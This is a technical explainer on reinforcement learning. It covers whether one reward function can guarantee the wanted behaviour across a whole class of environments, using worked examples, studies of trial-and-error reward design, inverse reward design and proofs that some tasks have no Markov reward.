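# Reward rules that guarantee behaviour in every environment of a given class

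## What it means for a reward to work in every environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. The designer specifies the reward, and the agent's behaviour follows from that reward and the environment. Most designers adjust the reward for one environment at a time, by trial or by computation, and start again when the environment changes. A reward rule supplies a reward for every environment with some stated structure. A class-wide guarantee is a proof that the rule makes the wanted behaviour the best one in all of those environments. Such proofs exist for some tasks, and for others there are proofs that no common reward can exist.

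### Environment, policy and return

A warehouse robot stands in a hall next to its charging dock. At each step it can wait, which leaves it in the hall, or go, which brings it to the dock with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. Once docked, it stays docked. The states (hall and dock), the actions and the transition probabilities together make up the environment, or controlled Markov process. Which outcomes are better depends on a reward function and a discount factor, which are not part of the environment. Together, the three form a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Always go" and "always wait" are two policies for the robot.

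Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on the step in which it docks and nothing otherwise. The return is the first reward, plus γ times the next, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.8. "Always wait" has a return of 0. For "always go", the expected return V satisfies V = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × V, because a failed attempt puts the robot back where it began, one step later. This gives V = 0.9/0.92, or about 0.98. No policy does better, so "always go" is optimal. If the robot also gets a reward of 0.3 for each step that ends in the hall, "always wait" has a return of 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5, while "always go" has an expected return of about 1.01. The optimal policy is then never to charge.

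Both of these are Markov rewards, meaning that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Doubling every reward doubles every return but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the absolute size of the rewards carries no information. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means something only through the preferences over behaviour that it expresses. They also observe that the same goal yields different behaviour when combined with different knowledge of the world. For example, the policy that serves the goal "get to the dock" changes with the floor plan. When the environment varies, the designer therefore has to think of the wanted behaviour as a set of policies for each environment, and ask whether one reward can pick out the right set every time.

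### The order of the quantifiers

Write W(E) for the policies that the designer would accept in environment E. Two claims about a class of environments look alike and differ a good deal in strength:

- For each environment E in the class, there is a reward whose optimal policies in E all lie in W(E).
- There is one reward whose optimal policies lie in W(E) for each environment E in the class.

Tuning a reward separately for each environment requires only the weaker claim that for each environment, some reward works. *MLREF* (2026), which describes a method for designing rewards with large language models, frames its problem this way. Given a fixed environment, a space of candidate rewards, a learning algorithm and a fitness score, the designer looks for the reward whose trained policy scores highest. The designer has to repeat the search for each new environment.

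Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, formally define the stronger claim. They consider procedures that translate a task description into a reward. Such a procedure receives the states, the actions, the starting state and the labels attached to states, but not the transition probabilities, and the reward it produces must be correct for all transition probabilities. They require this because a learning agent does not know those probabilities in advance, so it could not use a translation that needed them. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare the reward to a computer program that takes the environment as input and outputs the policy. Ideally, the same program would run correctly on every input.

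A common reward is trivially a reward for each environment. The converse fails, and a very small example is enough to see it.

### Two routes to a goal

Littman and colleagues give the agent a single choice between two routes. Route 1 passes through a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table, and then reaches the goal. Route 2 reaches the goal through a harmless state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise leads to another bad state that the agent can never leave. The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. Route 1 always fails and route 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p, so route 2 is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

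Let the goal pay +1 once, on arrival, and let every step in a bad state pay −r. Counting from the first step after the choice:

return of route 1 = −r + γ

expected return of route 2 = (1 − p)γ − p · r/(1 − γ)

The fraction r/(1 − γ) is what a penalty of r at every step forever adds up to. Route 2 comes out ahead when its expected return exceeds −r + γ, and collecting the terms in r turns that condition into

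r(1 − γ − p) > γp(1 − γ).

As long as p is smaller than 1 − γ the bracket on the left is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

r > γp(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p).

With γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1 this is 0.16, as Littman and colleagues report. At p = 0.2 the bracket is zero and the condition becomes 0 > 0.032, so no penalty works. For larger p the bracket is negative, and only a negative r can satisfy the condition. At p = 0.3, r would have to be below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for every step it spends in a bad state. Littman and colleagues note this option and reasonably dismiss it as a reward for bumping into things.

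A penalty of this sort fails because it depends only on the expected discounted number of visits, while the task depends only on whether there are any visits at all. The expected discounted number is exactly 1 for Route 1 and p/(1 − γ), which is 5p here, for Route 2, so the two routes receive the same penalty when p = 0.2.

Littman and colleagues make their point with the case p = 0.3, but the range below 0.2 shows more clearly that each environment can have a penalty that works without one penalty working in all of them. Every environment in that range has a penalty that works, but the penalty must exceed a threshold that is 0.48 at p = 0.15, 3.04 at p = 0.19 and 31.84 at p = 0.199, and that grows without bound as p approaches 0.2. No single penalty therefore works in all such environments with p strictly between 0 and 0.2. If the designer restricts the class to those with p at most 0.15,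 r = 0.5 works in every one.

The claim that no reward function exists at p = 0.3 holds only for rewards that treat all bad states alike. If the designer can set a different penalty for each bad state, they can give the one on route 1 a penalty of 1 and the trap a penalty of 0. Route 1 then returns −0.2 and route 2 returns 0.8(1 − p), which is the right order for every p below 1. But this reward is correct only for this floor plan. If the two bad states swap places, the same reward makes the agent take route 1 at any positive p.

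### What a shared rule may depend on

The repair just described assigns numbers to named states, so it makes sense only when all the environments have the same states. This can be true in a laboratory that keeps one workbench and varies the mass or friction of the objects on it, so that only the transition probabilities differ. But if the environments are buildings with different floor plans, a reward on "state 14" has no fixed meaning.

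A reward defined only on labels can apply to environments with quite different states. Alur and colleagues assume a fixed vocabulary of propositions, such as "goal" or "bad", and a function that lists which of them hold in each state. Someone still has to label the states. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, call their rule environment-independent because the reward values for each tier of states stay the same across environments, but they concede that sorting states into tiers takes knowledge of the particular environment. The guarantee depends on that sorting, so it doesn't stop an agent from walking into a table that nobody has labelled as an obstacle.

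A rule may also use memory, usually through a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state as events occur and sets the reward according to that state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office in which the agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three errands, but only in the prescribed order. In the two-route environment, the rule needs only one bit of memory to record whether the agent has touched a bad state. It gives +1 at the goal if the agent has not, and 0 otherwise. Route 1 then returns 0 and route 2 returns 0.8(1 − p), so the rule correctly favours route 2 for every p below 1.

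Littman and colleagues describe the remedy as remembering the first bad encounter and penalising only that one. If reaching the goal still earns a reward after such an encounter, the requirement becomes r > γp/(1 − p), and this bound again grows without limit, this time as p approaches 1. Their actual construction, built from a temporal logic with randomly expiring deadlines, avoids the problem because it treats failure as final and rewards only success.

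A rule may also compute a constant from each environment. For example, "Set r to twice γp(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p)" is correct everywhere in the class with p between 0 and 0.2. Formally this is one rule, although it produces infinitely many rewards. But if a rule may use any fact about the environment, it could be "solve the environment, find a wanted policy, and construct a reward for it". Tuning by hand would then count as a rule too, since it also maps environments to rewards, and the two orders of quantifiers would no longer differ. Computed constants are therefore a borderline case, and the sensible test is how hard the constant is to obtain. The agent would normally have to learn the exact value of p, but the designer may know an upper bound on p beforehand, which is enough to set a single fixed penalty. Alur and colleagues don't let rewards depend on the transition probabilities, which rules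 out the formula, but they allow rewards that depend on states, labels or memory.

### What the proof promises

Proofs about reward rules also differ in what they conclude. The most direct conclusion is that every optimal policy is in the wanted set. Showing that some optimal policy is wanted would not be enough, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, set a stronger condition, that all acceptable policies tie for the best return and every other policy falls strictly below them. They also study a looser version, in which the acceptable policies need only be near the best and above all the others. The looser version can sometimes be met when the strict one cannot. For example, take an environment with two states and two actions, where every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the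 second action in both states. Any Markov reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie makes the fourth tie with them too, but a lower reward for the second action puts all three above the fourth.

Sometimes the designer cannot say whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher risk of hitting an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues leave such trade-offs open and require only that the optimal policy be undominated (Pareto-optimal). In their environments, the agent can never leave a goal or an obstacle. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on one of these counts at some time. Many policies can meet this requirement. For example, where every path to the goal carries some risk, an agent that never moves is undominated, because any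 policy that might reach the goal might also hit an obstacle.

A guarantee can instead cover the whole ranking of policies. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid with a goal and a fire. A task defined only by its best policy does not distinguish an agent that stays at the start from one that walks into the fire. Preserving the whole ranking is a much stricter requirement than making the right policy optimal, but it is useful when the agent may not find the best policy.

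Finally, a proof may bound the regret, which is the expected return that a policy loses compared with the optimal one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) estimates an expert's unknown reward from demonstrations under several sets of transition probabilities. In each environment, the policy that is optimal for the estimate has some regret under the expert's true reward, and the paper bounds the largest such regret over the whole set of environments. This kind of guarantee tolerates small errors in the reward, which the all-or-nothing guarantees do not. But a policy with small regret can still fail at the task. In the two-route example with p = 0.1 and r = 0.17, route 2 returns 0.635 and route 1 returns 0.63, so an agent on the wrong route has a regret of only 0.005 even though it has no chance of doing the task.

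All of these differ from being good on average. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines an optimal reward as the one with the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments. A reward can meet that standard and still fail completely in an environment that rarely occurs.

### Reward as definition and reward as help

Rewards also serve a second purpose, as an experiment by Singh and colleagues shows. Their simulated agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one environment to the next. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, letting the agent learn for 75,000 steps. The best reward based on fitness alone, which gave a value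 for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Every reward that did better included a penalty for thirst.

Fitness was an adequate definition of the task, since an agent that maximised it would have to drink. The thirst penalty helped this particular learner discover drinking in the time it had. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to define the task and using it to lay a trail of "bread crumbs" that lets an agent learn the task efficiently. Their own results cover only the defining role. Most class-wide guarantees are limited in the same way, because they concern the policy that is optimal under the reward rather than the one a given algorithm learns.

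A reward can do one of the two jobs well and the other badly. The reward of +1 for a clean arrival defines the two-route task correctly for every p below 1, but in a large building an agent might wander for a very long time before receiving it once. The thirst penalty worked well only within a narrow range, and best when the penalty for being both thirsty and hungry was 0.04 larger than the penalty for hunger alone. That number came from a search that used one kind of learner and one family of grids. The kind of tuning that *MLREF* formalises scores the policy that training produces, so the score reflects both jobs at once, and only in the one environment where the designer ran it.

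## Tuning a reward for each environment, and inferring a common one

Most designers find a reward by trial and error and never look for a reward rule. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward this way. The designer writes a reward, trains an agent, checks what the agent does, changes the reward and trains again. The check usually relies on a simple measure of success, such as 1 for finishing the task and 0 for anything else. Training directly on that measure is often slow, because an agent that hardly ever succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards and adjust them until the agent does well on the measure.

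### Letting a program do the search

With a success measure in place, a program can run this loop. Eureka, a system from 2024, was the first to automate it fully with a language model. In each of five rounds, the language model writes 16 reward programs, an agent trains on each, and the best program becomes the starting point for the next round. *MLREF* keeps individual reward terms instead of whole programs. Its language model writes terms that each cover one aspect of the task, and the reward is their weighted sum. The weights depend partly on the language model's ratings and partly on how closely each term tracked the success measure in earlier training. After each round, the system keeps the terms from the variants that scored close to or above the best result so far. If no variant did, it goes back to the previous collection of terms.

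On 17 simulated robot tasks, *MLREF* beat the average score of its best rival by 25.2% in locomotion and by 6.6% in manipulation. But it came first on only 4 of the 7 locomotion tasks and 2 of the 10 manipulation tasks. It scored below Eureka on seven of those ten, so its higher average there comes from the other three. It also benefited from keeping the best of three complete runs. Each complete run has nine rounds of three variants, so each task requires 81 training runs before a final, much longer one.

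There is still a strong case for working this way. Someone who designs for one environment can use everything they know about it. In the two-route example, a designer who has measured p and found it below 0.2 can set a penalty that works there. The designer also doesn't need a theorem, so the method can be used on tasks like opening a cabinet with a robot arm. That task is one of those on which *MLREF* did best, and it falls outside the finite environments that most of the proofs cover. Tuning also rules out a reward that is correct in theory but too hard to learn from, because its agent scores badly. If a robot will only ever work in one warehouse, its owner only needs it to succeed there. And if a designer can write down several environments exactly, a linear program can look for a reward that fits them all.

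### What trial and error does to a reward

A reward's good score in one setting is weak evidence that it will score well in another. Booth and colleagues tested this on Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, using episodes of 200 steps. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They dropped the rewards that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

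The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One reward, for example, gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It led to about 94,000 steps without hunger out of a possible 400,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so some of the difference in rankings might reflect a change in the task rather than in the learner. Changing the learning rate can't change the optimal policy, yet the rankings for the two learning rates were nearly as unrelated. Results also depended on the algorithm. In a smaller test with 107 rewards, one reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 steps under A2C.

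Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid. The food and water moved to new corners for each training run, so the participants had to find one reward for all twelve layouts. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards had an optimal policy that did the task, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that was wrong in at least one layout.

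One participant's reward shows how this happens. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent standing at the water collects 0.5 on most steps without ever eating. Walking to the food is worthwhile only if the agent arrives before it gets thirsty again, and it has a 0.1 probability of getting thirsty on each step. On the smaller of the two grids in the study, the food is between 3 and 9 steps from the water. The agent completes the shortest walk without getting thirsty about 73% of the time (0.9³) and the longest about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). When the food is 9 steps away, the optimal policy is to stay at the water.

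Most participants (83%) judged how good each condition was and gave the best one the largest number. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over many steps, and Booth and colleagues identify the failure to consider this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Nearly all (97%) added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the success measure alone.

Overfitting appeared here too. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did better with one or more of three standard algorithms. A margin of 20,000 steps out of a million counted as better, which is a low bar, but some of the losses were large. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN with one that scored 1,031. The study covers a single small grid and mostly students, so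 the percentages may not carry over to professional teams, though in a larger environment a reward can be wrong in more ways and there are fewer ways to check it.

### A written reward as evidence

If designers get rewards wrong in this way, an agent might do better not to take the reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, a designer has lawns and dirt paths in mind and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later meets lava, for which the reward has no meaningful value. If the robot maximises the reward anyway, it may drive straight through the lava.

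The inference starts by describing each path with a list of feature counts φ, such as the number of steps, grass cells and lava cells. The true reward is a list of weights w that the robot does not know, and the true value of a path is w·φ, each count times its weight, added up. The designer writes down a different list of weights, the proxy, with a particular training environment in mind. Let φ̃ be the average counts that a robot following the proxy would collect there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour is by the true reward:

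P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β expresses how skilled the designer is, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | w) · P(w)

For example, suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can go around a lawn in 6 steps or across it in 4, two of them on grass. Under the true reward, each grass cell carries an extra penalty of either 3 or 0, with equal prior probability. Half the available proxies lead the robot around the lawn and half lead it across, and β is 1. The designer's proxy leads it around. If the penalty is 3, the true reward is −6 for going around and −10 for going across, so a designer would choose a proxy that leads around with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. If the penalty is 0, going across has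 a true reward of −4, and that probability is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The robot should therefore assign a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 0.89, to the penalty being 3.

The robot's hypotheses can also include a penalty of 100 for a lava cell. No path in the training environment touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every exponential, and the robot's belief about lava does not change.

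To plan its path, the robot draws a sample of possible true rewards and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them, because maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. In simulated grids with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. The advantage persisted when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, though every method did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They did not test the assumption about designers on people, but picked the proxies themselves, some of them at random.

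### A separate reward for each training environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to make the designer's work easier. A designer who wants one reward for several training environments tends to go round in circles, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and leave it to the program to combine them:

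P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) · … · P(proxy N | w, environment N)

Multiplying the terms is valid if the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others. In a new environment, the robot plans with a single common reward, the mean of the resulting distribution.

Two user studies compared this method with designing one reward for all the environments at once. In one, 30 people used sliders to set the penalties for different terrains in five grids. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move past a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, the combined reward had 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen, and participants rated the method 84.6% higher for ease of use. Some of the reduction in regret might have come from the Bayesian inference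 alone, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the rewards designed for all environments at once, and found that separate design still had lower regret.

The participants were recruited from an online marketplace and were not engineers. The screen showed them the path the robot should take, and they only had to find numbers that reproduced it. In practice the designer also has to decide what the robot should do, which was not part of the studies.

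### Rewards that agree in one environment and differ in the next

Both methods use only the behaviour that a designer's reward produces in training, and many different rewards produce the same behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reviews how an agent can choose among them. It can adopt any reward that fits, but this often fails in new environments. It can prepare for the worst reward that fits, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, but this can make it too cautious. It can average the rewards that fit, as Ratner and colleagues do, but the result then depends on the prior. Even a prior that gives equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal.

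*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, even unlimited feedback from one environment may not distinguish the true reward from one that reverses a comparison in another environment. Every piece of feedback, whether a demonstration, a correction or a choice between two paths, amounts to a statement about the difference between the feature counts of two paths. Suppose a second environment allows a difference that is not a linear combination of the differences in the first. Then some direction u in weight space is at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to all of those in the second. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights leaves every comparison in the first environment unchanged, but if the multiple is large enough and has the right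 sign, it reverses a comparison in the second.

In the obvious case, u points along the lava weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which two sensors agree on every cell during training, so moving weight from one to the other changes nothing until the robot reaches a cell where they disagree. The theorem shows only that some comparison is wrong in the second environment, possibly one between two paths that no good policy would take. In the lava and sensor examples, though, the error affects the robot's route.

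To see how common such ambiguity is, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a 2 × 3 grid with grey cells, white cells and a terminal cell. For each layout they computed every pair of weights on grey and white consistent with its optimal behaviour. Multiplying both weights by a positive number doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so the pairs form a wedge in the plane. The wedge was thin for some layouts and much wider for others, typically those with more grey cells. They present the results as 200 drawings and don't report a typical width. The ambiguity is also milder than the one in the theorem, because these wedges come from optimal demonstrations only, and a wedge can remain even when the environment allows differences in every direction.

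### When the transitions or the discount change slightly

A reward inferred in one environment is not guaranteed to be even roughly right in a very similar one, if the reward may be any function of state, action and next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this for rewards inferred from a policy, under the usual assumptions that the policy is optimal or optimal with some noise. If the transition probabilities differ at all between the two environments, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the policy equally well in the first are as far apart as possible in the second, measured by how they rank policies.

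A slippery grid illustrates this. A robot that tries to go right ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. One reward pays 1 for any move that ends further right, −1 for any that ends further left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. Another pays −1 for a move straight right, 2 for either diagonal move to the right, the opposite amounts for moves to the left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. Trying to go right on slippery ground earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so the robot's behaviour there cannot reveal which reward it is following. On dry ground every move goes straight, and the robot does best by going right under the first reward and left under the second.

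The same method works when the ground is barely slippery, but the rewards must be more extreme. If the robot slips only 1% of the time and going straight right has a reward of −1, slipping needs a reward of 199 to bring the average to 1. Ruling out such extreme rewards avoids this particular example. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards avoids some of their negative results, provided that the set contains the true reward, but they expect their overall conclusions to stay much the same.

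A similar result holds for the discount factor in any environment where actions have some effect. Suppose an agent can go from a start state to an end state either directly or through a middle state. We can add γX to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to γX and the two changes cancel. This is a case of potential-based shaping. If the discount factor in the new setting is γ′, the route through the middle state gains (γ − γ′)X. With γ = 0.9, γ′ = 0.89 and X = 1,000, the gain is 10, which can easily outweigh everything else in the reward.

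Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Ratner and colleagues both consider only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. This kind of restriction can help, but it also creates a risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would come close to the true reward, and the inference would produce a wrong one.

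### How many environments, and which

Feedback from several environments reduces the ambiguity. With d features, the space of weights has at most d independent directions, so d environments cover them all if each adds a new one. That removes the ambiguity in the theorem of Larian and colleagues, but the wedges may still be wide.

Larian and colleagues have a procedure for choosing which environments to learn from. It lists every inequality on the weights that feedback could reveal in any of the training environments, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until it has covered the list. It then chooses the pieces of feedback in the same way. They tried it on two families of 50 grids each, one of them with lava, and held back 10 grids from each family for testing. With demonstrations as feedback, the procedure used an average of 4.3 of the 40 training grids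 in the family without lava and 5.5 in the family with lava. With emergency stops, which each reveal one inequality about one path, it used 12.0 in the lava family. The learned rewards had zero regret on the held-back grids without lava and almost none on those with lava.

Which environments are used seems to matter more than how many. When Larian and colleagues drew the same amount of feedback at random, the feedback came from slightly more grids (5.2 and 7.1 for demonstrations), but the learned rewards still had clearly higher regret. However, the procedure needs a teacher who knows the true reward and all the transition probabilities and never makes a mistake, and a designer who knew the true weights could just write them down. The counts show roughly how few environments can be enough when someone with full knowledge chooses them. A designer without that knowledge should expect to need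 more.

In Ratner and colleagues' experiments with people, participants took longer to find a reward when only a few produced the right path, but the reward inferred from those environments had lower regret in new ones, because a reward that passes a strict test is likely to be close to the true one. Writing separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem, and with only two, the trade-off was easy with either method. Separate design had lower regret with 3, 5, 7 and 9 environments, but it saved a significant amount of time only with 5.

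All these methods assume that a common reward exists, but no common penalty exists for the two-route environment. Any penalty tuned on a finite set of values of p below 0.2 fails at values closer to 0.2, and adding more training environments only changes where it fails.

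## When no single reward serves every environment

Whether a common reward exists depends on what counts as the task. Abel and colleagues consider three ways of stating one, for a finite environment with a fixed starting state and discount factor:

- a list of acceptable policies, each of which picks one definite action in every state;
- a ranking of such policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
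- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This suits tasks like "get to the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least to the halfway point within twenty".

A reward realises a task if the returns from the starting state are in the required order. For a list of acceptable policies, those policies must tie for the best return. For a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, the returns must agree with every comparison in the ranking. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can realise, even in a single environment.

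### A task that no Markov reward can express

Consider an environment with two states and two actions, where either action moves the agent to the other state. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. If "12" means taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, the acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and b₁ and b₂ those in the second. The agent is in the first state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the second state at the steps between. A policy that takes action i in the first state and action j in the second therefore has the return

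(aᵢ + γbⱼ)/(1 − γ²).

The returns of policies 12 and 21 sum to (a₁ + a₂ + γb₁ + γb₂)/(1 − γ²), and so do the returns of policies 11 and 22. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than the other two, and if they tie for the best return, all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or discount factor would not allow a reward to express this task. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is a more familiar task of the same kind.

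*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. They are the sets a designer can produce by choosing some allowed actions in each state and accepting every policy that uses only those actions. In the two-state environment, there are three ways to choose the allowed actions in each state, so a Markov reward can make 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies optimal. The other six are the pair 12 and 21, the pair 11 and 22, and the four sets of three policies. The looser standard, under which the acceptable policies need not tie, allows the sets of three, but the sum above still rules out the two pairs. The result also excludes tasks that require randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock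 would be just as good.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, to see how common such failures are. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them differed more from one another. Designers don't pick acceptable policies at random, though, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a practical task has no suitable reward.

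### Finding a reward with a linear program

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a reward for a given environment and task, or shows that there is none. It first computes, for each policy, the expected discounted number of times ρ(s, a) that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is then

V = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The numbers ρ follow from the environment and the policy, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards R(s, a). A linear program can therefore search for rewards, within fixed bounds, that give all acceptable policies the same return and every rival a return lower by at least ε. It makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards do the job, and otherwise no reward does. In the two-state task, let v be the common return of 12 and 21. The returns of 11 and 22 also add up to 2v,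 but each may be at most v − ε, so ε cannot be positive.

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million deterministic policies, but the program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If only one policy is acceptable, it has 30 neighbours. Comparing these is enough because the agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, there would be such a path to it from an acceptable policy. That path would leave the acceptable set through a neighbour at least as good as an acceptable policy, which the constraints forbid. So every optimal policy is acceptable. The path from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must then pass through a neighbour just before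 it enters the acceptable set, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour.

The method takes time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description if the rewards can take any value. If they must be 0 or 1, finding a reward for a ranking of policies is NP-hard.

In one test, an agent moved through a grid with a goal and a fire, slipping sideways 35% of the time, and the acceptable policies were two very cautious routes. Under both, an agent next to the fire steers in a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. Q-learning soon found one of these policies with the reward from the linear program, but it settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the designed reward benefited from all the knowledge in the list of acceptable policies.

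The method extends to several environments if they have the same states and actions. The unknown rewards are then the same in each, so the designer can combine the constraints into one larger program. Solving it gives either a reward that works in all the environments or a proof that none exists. This requires a finite list of environments and the exact transition probabilities of each. As the two-route example showed, checking finite lists is not enough to show that a single reward works for an infinite class.

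### Possible in each environment but not in both

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a reward in each of two environments and still have no common one. Their example has a starting state, a left state and a right state. From the start, either action takes the agent left or right with equal probability. After that, the environments differ:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment X | stay | switch sides |
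| Environment Y | switch sides | stay |

The task in both environments is to take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. This brings the agent to the left state in X and the right state in Y, and keeps it there.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, with L for each step on the left and R for each step on the right. In X, an agent on the right gets R + γL/(1 − γ) if it follows the task and R + γR/(1 − γ) if it stays on the right forever, so the task requires L > R. In Y, the same comparison for an agent on the left requires R > L. Swapping where the two actions lead therefore reverses which state needs the higher reward.

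With L = 1, R = −1, no reward at the start and γ = 0.95, the wanted behaviour gives the highest possible return in X, 18.05, but the lowest possible in Y, −18.05. If a designer tuned this reward in X and then moved the agent to Y, the agent would take the wrong action in both states.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. This conclusion is stronger than what they prove, because their counterexample covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action.

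### Paying for the action

If the designer wants a single policy, rewarding actions solves the problem. The reward is 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, so its return is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. An agent that might take a different action gets less. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the policy is optimal in every environment with the same states and actions. The only other optimal policies are those that differ from it in states they never reach. In environments X and Y, the designer can give a reward of 1 for action 1 on the left, action 2 on the right and either action at the start.

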